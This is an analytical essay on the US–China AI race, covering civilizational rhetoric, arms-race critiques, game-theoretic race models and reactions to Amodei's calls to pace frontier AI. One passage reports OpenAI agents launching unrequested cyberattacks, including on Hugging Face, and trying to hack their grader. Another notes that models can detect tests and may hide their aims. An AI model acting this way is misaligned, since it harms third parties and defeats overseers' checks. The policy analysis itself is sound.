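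McInerney found writers and officials describing a contest between civilizations rather than governments. Craig Smith, a journalist who had worked with Schmidt's commission, attributed China's advantage in AI partly to Confucius and wrote of Chinese citizens' "docility". In 2023 a US Air Force general, Richard Moore, suggested that American military AI was more ethical because American society was Judeo-Christian. McInerney links such remarks to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1993 prediction that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures. She argues that a conflict arising from people's identities leaves little to negotiate.

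She then compares this language with American alarm about Japanese industry in the 1980s. In 1982 two men killed Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman in Detroit, because they blamed Japan for the loss of car workers' jobs. She draws a more recent parallel with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *MIT Technology Review* found that 88% of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage. In 2021 Republican senators proposed barring Chinese citizens from graduate study in science and engineering in the United States, but their bill failed.

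The Japanese comparison is the most useful part of her argument. Japan was a democracy and an ally, so fear of a hostile dictatorship cannot explain how Americans treated it. That makes it more plausible that prejudice also contributes to American feeling about China. But China is an authoritarian state and a military rival, and much American suspicion would exist without prejudice.

Her method cannot show how common the civilizational language is, because she searched for articles about a race and selected the ones that seemed relevant, with no comparison group. It also does not show that talk about AI caused the China Initiative, which grew out of broader worries about the theft of trade secrets. Many people tell the race story without mentioning culture, and Sacks's test of an 80% market share would make as much sense if the rival were Germany.

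McInerney regards Beijing's violence against Uyghur Muslims as real and well documented, and wants writers to explain it by politics and economics rather than Chinese culture. An earlier essay by the AI Now Institute similarly objected to the phrase "values war" because it implied that other parts of the world had no values of their own. Such language continued beyond the period McInerney studied. Povolny (2025) reports in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* that after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, an executive at Palantir, an American defence software company, told investors that "we are at war with China".

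### Whether AI can have an arms race

The objection to the phrase "arms race" comes largely from people who study war. Heather Roff, a scholar of military ethics, wrote in 2019 that the label "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Paul Scharre quotes her in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He starts from the point that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, and argues that countries' competition to use it in their armed forces does not fit the usual definition of an arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and called the contest an "adoption competition", which will be won by the military whose organization learns to use the technology.

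Justin Sherman, in an essay summarized by the homeland-security news site HSToday, said the race label made one country's gain look like the other's defeat and ignored how much the American and Chinese AI industries depended on each other. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would better serve American interests. An essay from CEPA, a Washington think tank, says people usually announce an arms race to get more money or to criticize whoever is in charge.

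Correcting the "arms race" label does not lower the stakes, as Scharre's own history shows. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods, and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62%, China's was 6% and India's was below 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. Steam engines and factories were not weapons either, but the countries that adopted them late suffered heavily. Someone who wants the United States to win could cite these figures in support.

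Scharre also takes the real military uses of AI seriously. He adds to his earlier warning about unsafe systems that AI could make wars faster, more violent and harder to stop. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) calls an aggressive Chinese Communist Party a very real threat but warns against exaggerated claims of a race. The narrower description has a practical advantage. A government worried about autonomous weapons can negotiate about those weapons and their testing, but nobody could negotiate a limit on something as broad as electricity.

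### Why some ethics advocates distrust talk of extinction

Many AI ethics advocates are wary of AI safety researchers, even though both groups want rules and dislike the race, because the companies building advanced AI also talk about its dangers. In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objects that the comparison with nuclear war encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that helped drive the nuclear arms race.

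Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes a harsher charge in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). He starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He thinks that AI companies instead advertise enormous future dangers, making present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and implying that only the companies can handle the technology.

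Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and some other executives signed a call for a pause in developing new language models, and none of them paused. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a law aimed largely at existing harms. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written. Within months, he says, she was pushing to weaken the Act. He thinks the executives are more likely to have noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than to have planned this together.

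The sequence does not show that fear of extinction weakened the Act, though it is suggestive. European governments also worried about falling behind the United States, which would have been reason enough to weaken it. Many people who warn about extinction have no company to protect. Telling governments that a product might kill everyone is also a strange way to avoid regulation, because a government that believed the warning would have grounds to shut the company down.

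James O'Sullivan makes the same complaint about the neglect of present harms in a Noema essay, and he gives a better example. President Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but its strictest duties applied to developers of the largest models. O'Sullivan also grants that superintelligence theorists clarified questions about control, which later helped policymakers.

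Trump rescinded the order within days of taking office, ending reporting duties that Arbel and Tokson describe as basic. The repeal rested on the argument that such burdens would hold America back in a race with China, and it removed both the rules that safety researchers valued and the passages that ethics advocates valued. The two groups also want some of the same tools, including independent audits, tests before release and legal liability, and Abiri's article cites both deepfakes and runaway AGI in support of the same conclusion.

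AI ethics advocates and people who worry about losing control of AI still disagree about who should have power over it. If a few companies are building something that could escape human control, a government might reasonably license those few and keep everyone else out. Many ethics advocates would see that as giving lasting control of the technology to the companies that most need outside scrutiny.

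## The AI safety case against racing

AI safety researchers argue that a government racing to superintelligence for its own security would probably end up less secure, however dangerous its rival, so even someone deeply suspicious of China could accept their case against racing. Some of them defend this view with mathematical models in which each competitor does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Such models are useful for finding out which assumptions the argument needs and how much the conclusion changes when one of them changes, but they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

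### How competitors trade safety for speed

The best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates China's 2017 plan. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest skill minus safety builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

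A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only adds to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50% for two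 teams and 80% for five. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, it is zero.

More surprisingly, this race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about their skills. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, so that skill matters more than cutting corners, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own skill or its rival's. If each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If both teams know both skills, the risk is 42%, because a leader who can see a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

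Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a milder conclusion with a model of states competing for a dangerous military technology. When states learn about each other, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in this model except in very decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory. The 2013 race is fully decisive because the highest score always wins. How much governments should fear openness therefore depends on whether a slight lead in AI would greatly improve the chance of victory, and people who want to race disagree about that too.

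Both models assume that precautions cost speed. If safer AI were also better AI, nobody would have a reason to skimp.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Two governments each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. Winning the race is worth 1, mutual restraint 0.5, losing 0, and a catastrophe −4. If racing ends in catastrophe with probability q, a government that races alone wins with probability 1 − q and otherwise gets −4, so racing alone has an expected value of (1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q. That is higher than the value of mutual restraint only if q is below 10%.

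Now suppose that q is 15% when one country races and 20% when both do, and that in a two-sided race each is equally likely to win. The payoffs to one government are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| **Race** | 0.25 | −0.4 |

Each government does best to match its rival, whether the rival races or holds back, though both would prefer mutual restraint. On these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 45% likely to do the same. If a second racer raised the risk to 25%, holding back would be better even against a rival who was racing.

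Each government's beliefs about the risk therefore matter more than the true risk, which neither knows. A government that puts the risk at 5% values racing alone at 0.75 and will race even if it is sure its rival won't. A more cautious rival that expects this should, by its own estimates, race too. One optimistic government is enough to start a race, so convincing one side that superintelligence is dangerous achieves little unless the other knows that side is convinced and agrees about the danger.

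The 10% threshold also depends on the payoffs. If a catastrophe counts as −9, the threshold falls to 5%. If a government values mutual restraint at only 0.2, perhaps because it expects the other side to cheat, the threshold rises to 16%. Some published guesses at the risk are far above all these thresholds. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a range of 25% to 75% for unrestrained development, with the upper figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Those figures are judgments too, and someone who puts the risk at 1% can accept the arithmetic and still want to race.

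### Slowing down when rivals can respond

In the 2013 model, the teams choose once. Real competitors can watch each other and change course, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their development speed at every moment, from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances independently at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which can grow as the gap widens.

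When the risk is low, the two firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing, which means keeping roughly to the safety line, is. At middling levels of risk both are possible, as in the table above, and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm that can keep its best systems secret for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This is almost the reverse of the 2013 warning about information, because firms that can respond to each other can also punish cheating, but only if they can see it. Fudenberg and Koh modelled profit-seeking companies, but they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

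Gan's model suggests that one competitor who slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In the model, the period in which AI takes over AI research, ending when it surpasses human scientists, lasts 18 months if three companies race all-out. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow only part of the way. Most of the haste comes from the prize for arriving first, but this finding depends partly on the starting assumption. Gan fixed the racing speed in advance, then adjusted how much an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning the prize until the model produced that speed.

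### A hostile rival who has fallen behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that whether a bigger lead is safer depends on how hostile the rival is and how far behind. People who want the United States to win usually assume that a bigger American lead is safer. In the paper's model, two states can each deploy a new technology now or wait until they understand it. Deploying a more powerful version makes a state more likely to win, but also makes a disaster that hurts both states more likely.

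If hostility is moderate, or the lagging country is not very capable, that country waits and takes risks only once it catches up, so a large lead keeps the danger down. If hostility is intense and the lagging country is fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it barely understands, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. If it then catches up, it can get the same results with a safer version, and the risk to both countries falls.

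This result is awkward for supporters of export controls, since the United States and China are plausibly closer to the second case than the first. It does not follow that Washington should help Beijing catch up. Stafford and his co-authors warn against reading the result so broadly and suggest that reducing hostility may do more good. In their model, more hostility never makes a disaster less likely.

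They also found that a little safety research can backfire. If engineers make the most powerful version of a weapon somewhat safer, a government that had been too frightened to use it may go ahead. Each improvement reduces the total danger only when the technology is already fairly safe.

An experiment with human players gives some support to the idea about laggards. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development while the experimenters varied the maximum risk. Unsafe choices were more closely related to players' position in the race than to the level of risk or their attitudes to risk. The risk fell on the player who took it, so the experiment does not show how people behave when a gamble could also destroy their rival.

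### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against the hawks from their own premises. Anyone who wants a race to superintelligence has to assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. They also have to assume that governments understand this and act to survive, since otherwise there would be no rival to outrun. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, the country that races has to get past three dangers, one after another.

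The first danger of racing is war. If China believed that an American project was about to cancel its nuclear deterrent, it would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could avoid an attack if China did not grasp what was at stake, but then China would not be racing. It could also hide the project, but the data centres are probably too large for that. China might not attack if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the technology, but that would give it more reason to attack.

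Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they also argue that the risk is greater if the hawks are right that AI could bring total military superiority. Rivals would match a gradual improvement, so only a very sudden jump in ability would bring that superiority. Such a jump would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system, and losing control of something stronger than every army would be about as bad as an accident can be.

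Even a project that got this far would give the few people running it a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A race makes that more dangerous because the work would be hurried and secret, with little room for courts or legislators to supervise it.

Hawks often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think these dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The worked example above has the same structure at a 15% risk. Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint a value of 10, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. With those values, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. They therefore argue that inspections can be far from perfect.

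The one-in-nine figure depends on valuing restraint far above everything else, which a hawk would dispute. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing looks rational. The United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese domination no better than losing control. A government that cares only about survival would take the 10% risk. An agreement that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse the choice, so the case against racing depends heavily on whether the two countries could make one that lasted. It also depends on treating Chinese domination and human extinction as different, because a government that rates them as equally bad will accept almost any risk smaller than the risk of losing the race.

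### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues also identify three risks in a race to superintelligence, two of which overlap with Katzke and Futerman's. The rival could overtake, the competition could lead to war, or everyone could lose control of what they have built. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the risk of losing control is new.

A country can lead for years and still fall behind, and a modest lead may not be worth much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a country with very advanced AI might well defeat one with today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. On an imaginary scale of capability, a country at level 30 may dominate one at level 15 but be unable to dominate one at level 29. Getting that far ahead is hard when a rival can copy or steal the leader's technology. The paper cites a five-level scale of computer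 security whose top level requires the ability to stop a determined attack by a major state. Most people put AI companies at level two or three.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the hawks' view with a payoff table in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2, and being left behind 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the extra danger. But a country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the danger of a two-sided race is not enough to make their case. They also need racing alone to be worth less than 4 and a country's own behaviour to affect whether its rival races. Evidence that China would race regardless would considerably weaken the second claim.

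Rendall and his co-authors are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman about predicting war. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless software development, and they expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack becomes more likely if one side can see that the other's AI is improving itself very quickly. They also worry about less deliberate routes to war. Nobody can count AI systems as they count missiles, so two governments might each conclude that they were stronger. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had broken into its systems. And most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims, so a race would make the dispute over the island more dangerous.

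The argument that people could lose control of AI starts from how companies train it. Trainers reward a system for doing what they want, but they can't easily tell why it behaves that way, and a system with quite different aims may behave just as well during training. The most capable models can often detect when someone is testing them. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Others think the risk is small, and Rendall and his co-authors accept that the question is open. They argue that a race increases the danger because careful governments can honestly disagree about what is safe, and the least careful of them may go ahead.

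Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the pace of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Much of their work consists of testing for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, which is of little use if nobody can stop development when a test reveals a problem. Even if researchers learned to make AI perfectly obedient, other dangers would remain, such as criminals or dictators misusing it, or people gradually handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back.

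There is some evidence that competition erodes precautions. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Two years before he wrote, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers were getting between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain part of the change. His examples come from rival companies, mostly in the same country, and he does not show that governments would behave the same way.

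### Whether speed could make AI safer

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks faster development would reduce the danger by shortening the uncertain years before AGI. She compares those years with 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other helped produce repeated crises. She also expects AGI itself to help, for example by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

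Kreps does not recommend a secret sprint. She assumes that governments and leading companies can roughly see each other's progress from published test results, the size of training runs and the computing power in use. She admits that a country could be at a disadvantage if it opened up while its rival stayed silent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make both sides more secretive. If they are right, racing would remove the visibility her argument depends on. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports her on openness, but in their model openness helps firms slow down together.

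Kreps's case for speeding up also depends on her estimate that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, because a long period of uncertainty is worth shortening. Rendall and his co-authors say many researchers now expect AGI within ten years. If those researchers are right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and speeding up would mainly leave less time for people working on safety.

Another argument for speed is that researchers need powerful AI to learn how to control it, and that such AI could do some of the research. This is a good reason not to stop AI development altogether. But researchers also need time with each generation of AI, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that faster AI development will not speed up legislation or negotiations between the United States and China.

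Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a country far enough ahead can pause for safety. Something similar happens in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the leading firm goes a chosen distance past the safety line and then stops, while the follower keeps racing to catch up. The leader can accept this because losing some of its lead would hurt it less than a disaster would. A government that expected China to use a tie to dominate it would find losing its lead much harder to accept, so Dario Amodei and others want the United States to keep its lead while both countries slow down.

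## The case for keeping a lead while slowing down together

Some people want the United States to restrict China's chip supply, stay ahead in AI and still persuade China to slow down with it. They are counting on the lead to give the United States time and bargaining power. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to ensure companies can build data centres in America. It also wants American and Chinese officials to draft guidelines on fast-moving AI together and prepare ways to verify compliance. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to get ready to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

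Dario Amodei's essays are the clearest record of this position, because he spent nearly two years arguing for keeping a lead before he accepted the slowdown. His company, Anthropic, has a great deal of money at stake in the outcome.

### How Amodei came to want a slowdown

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, mostly about the good that AI could do, proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its own chip supply, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and a share of AI's benefits as an incentive, until even hostile governments preferred to stop competing. The plan did not call for anyone to slow down, and it expected China to give up competing.

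DeepSeek's reasoning model, released three months later, made some people doubt that American export controls were working. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei replied that the cost of a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year, and that DeepSeek was following the same trend. He expected several companies to make models of that quality cheaply while spending far more on stronger ones, and on that view chips would still decide who led.

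In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the method for building AI was too simple to suppress, and that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going because nobody could enforce a promise to stop. He allowed only that denying those countries chips might give democracies a buffer of a few years, in which they could build AI more carefully.

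Anthropic made a similar argument that May in a policy paper, "2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership". The company said the democracies' lead was in computing power and admitted that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. In one scenario, Washington preserves the lead by tightening export controls and stopping distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. In the other, China catches up and shapes the norms for AI. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028*, a summary of the paper, the first scenario would also leave room for constructive talks with China on safety.

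Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Members would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and renounce AI-powered repression. Democracies would join first, then any country willing to meet the standards. He dismissed the aim of spreading an American technology stack around the world as a habit left over from the internet and telecommunications, which put him at odds with David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He also wanted governments to coordinate on AI's dangers, but as members of the coalition, and he offered China no separate bargain.

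Three months later, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

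His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with governments' help where competition law was an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

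Amodei still thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense. In his view, models were then so weak that studying their alignment (whether their aims match what people want) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he now believed that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, a commentary in the French journal Le Grand Continent, wrote that this was the first time a laboratory had bound itself without waiting for others, though only to modest measures.

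### How much time a lead can buy

The plan depends on a condition that Bauschard (2026) singles out in *The Race to What?*, that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slow by more, China could pass them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts that lead at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, while Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more. Amodei hopes for one or two years. On the Asia Society's figure, the lead would cover three months of that at most, and the remaining nine or more would have to come from a wider lead or from Chinese agreement.

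The American lead looks large enough to allow for ordinary regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules safety advocates want would cost American companies perhaps 1 or 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. However, asking companies to delay for a year is a much larger request than asking them to run safety tests.

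Someone also has to measure the lead. Nathan Lambert, an AI writer, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models had improved during pretraining, the first stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The figure would miss progress made in later stages of training, and it could show the size of the American lead only if Chinese companies published theirs.

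Defenders of the plan can answer that measuring the American lead in months on a benchmark understates it. In an intelligence explosion, a lead in chips could become a much larger lead in models, because chips limit how many AI systems a country can put to work on research. A larger lead would let Washington slow down for longer, but it would also give Beijing more reason to be afraid.

Amodei wanted the United States to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling, on Chinese use of data centres abroad and on distillation. Companies would also have to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft. He hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but said a joint speed limit would be "very difficult" because of the military incentives. *Silly* (2026), a post on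 the blog A Plebe's Site, quotes those remarks and argues that even hoping for the weapons ban is foolish, because other countries could detect nuclear tests from far away, but laboratories develop AI behind firewalls.

### The replies

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, answered within hours. He agreed on the need to pace the frontier, said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, and promised to admit independent evaluators too, according to the text in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Two days before the essay appeared, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued against slowing down, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

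Trump rejected the idea the next day and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On 14 September, he called it a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, a remark Alberto admired in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Some commentators sided with the president, including Leavy (2026), who praised his instinct in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

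Beijing also criticised the plan. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, argued in *Targeting China's AI* that Amodei wanted to choke off China first and negotiate afterwards, and called the plan a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry described the essay as further proof that America sought "technological hegemony in AI". The Next Web observed in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. According to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, the foreign ministry was milder, posting on X that AI needed an "open, inclusive" approach and urging everyone to drop "fear-mongering and confrontation".

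### Who would profit

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. Karpf objects to the industry policing itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing told the Global Times that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models.

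Amodei's text gives them some support. He promises that companies would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing, which is attractive to whoever is ahead. The measures against chip sales and distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That autumn, a draft bill that Anthropic had been taking around Congress leaked, and Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, found it similar to another bill, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker.

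The share sale cannot explain Amodei's support for chip controls, because he was arguing for them in 2024, long before the sale. The charge is harder to dismiss for his conversion to a slowdown, which came when Anthropic was ahead. On the other side, Nvidia would lose sales under tighter controls. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft all warned against limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese officials who denounce the controls want the chips. Since everyone in this argument has something to gain, it is more useful to ask whether a company supports rules that go against its own interests. Anthropic's record on that is mixed, since it has let evaluators in but also promoted the weaker bill.

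### Leverage or a trap

Supporters of chip controls compare them to weapons in an arms negotiation, which a country gives up only as part of a treaty. They argue that China would have little reason to accept a joint slowdown if it had as many chips as the United States, but would prefer one to a race it expected to lose. They predict that controls will preserve the American lead, that American companies will use part of that lead to work on safety, and that Beijing will become more interested in limits as the chip shortage hurts China.

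The opposite reading starts from the security dilemma. Chinese leaders who hear that Washington must stay ahead may conclude that an offer to slow down together is a way to do so. Bauschard argues that a very large American lead would make China think its time to act was running out. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci thinks a government will not readily negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He suggests starting from what both sides could lose, as the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear arms did. On this reading, Beijing will reject the offer, build its own chips and use any American pause to catch up.

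Even sincere restraint can backfire. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which the American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team thought the carrier was now better placed to attack and harder to hit. This was a single exercise about ships, but China could similarly misread an American AI slowdown that kept chip controls in place.

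So far the evidence on the lead counts against the first reading. The Asia Society notes that the gap in models narrowed while Washington was tightening its controls. Brookings says that the controls, together with a lack of capital, have left Chinese laboratories short of computing power. Both can be true, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. But if the controls only delay China in catching up, the United States will have a shrinking lead to bargain with.

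American companies have begun to use up small parts of their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would try a 14-day version, and it delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effects with a forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, the 14-day version by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up, and the pretraining delay by two or three days. All these estimates are uncertain medians, and the last is probably a little low.

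Beijing's public answer in September fits the second reading, although it might have said the same about any American proposal. Its conduct that month was less hostile, as the two governments held talks on AI and set up a hotline for incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, had urged them to use the talks to discuss moderating the speed of development, but neither government has agreed to slow down. The talks also don't show that chip controls gave Washington leverage, because Trump had relaxed them in December 2025, as Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent* (2026) recounts. An offer from Beijing to accept limits in return for chips would be much better evidence of leverage.

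Amodei still supports export controls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei now backs three bills to tighten them and argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead would last. He would instead have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China kept racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This would test Chinese intentions sooner than Amodei's plan, but it would use up some of the lead before Washington got anything in return.

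## What China says, and whether it is racing

Under Lifland's plan for an American pause, the United States would give up a lot to learn what Beijing wants. A good deal of evidence is already public. Chinese leaders have repeatedly stated their position on AI since 2023, and outsiders can compare it with Beijing's domestic economic plans and Chinese companies' computing power.

### Cooperation in Beijing's terms

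Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. He said every country has an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system, and he opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang followed it with an action plan for global AI governance. As Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke recount in The Wire China, Li called for global technical standards and for "global solidarity" to develop AI while keeping it safe, controllable and fair.

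The White House published its own plan the same month, with an epigraph in which Trump demanded "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". *AI's Great Power Paradox*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, compares the two plans and attributes China's cooperative language to a mixture of real conviction and diplomatic strategy.

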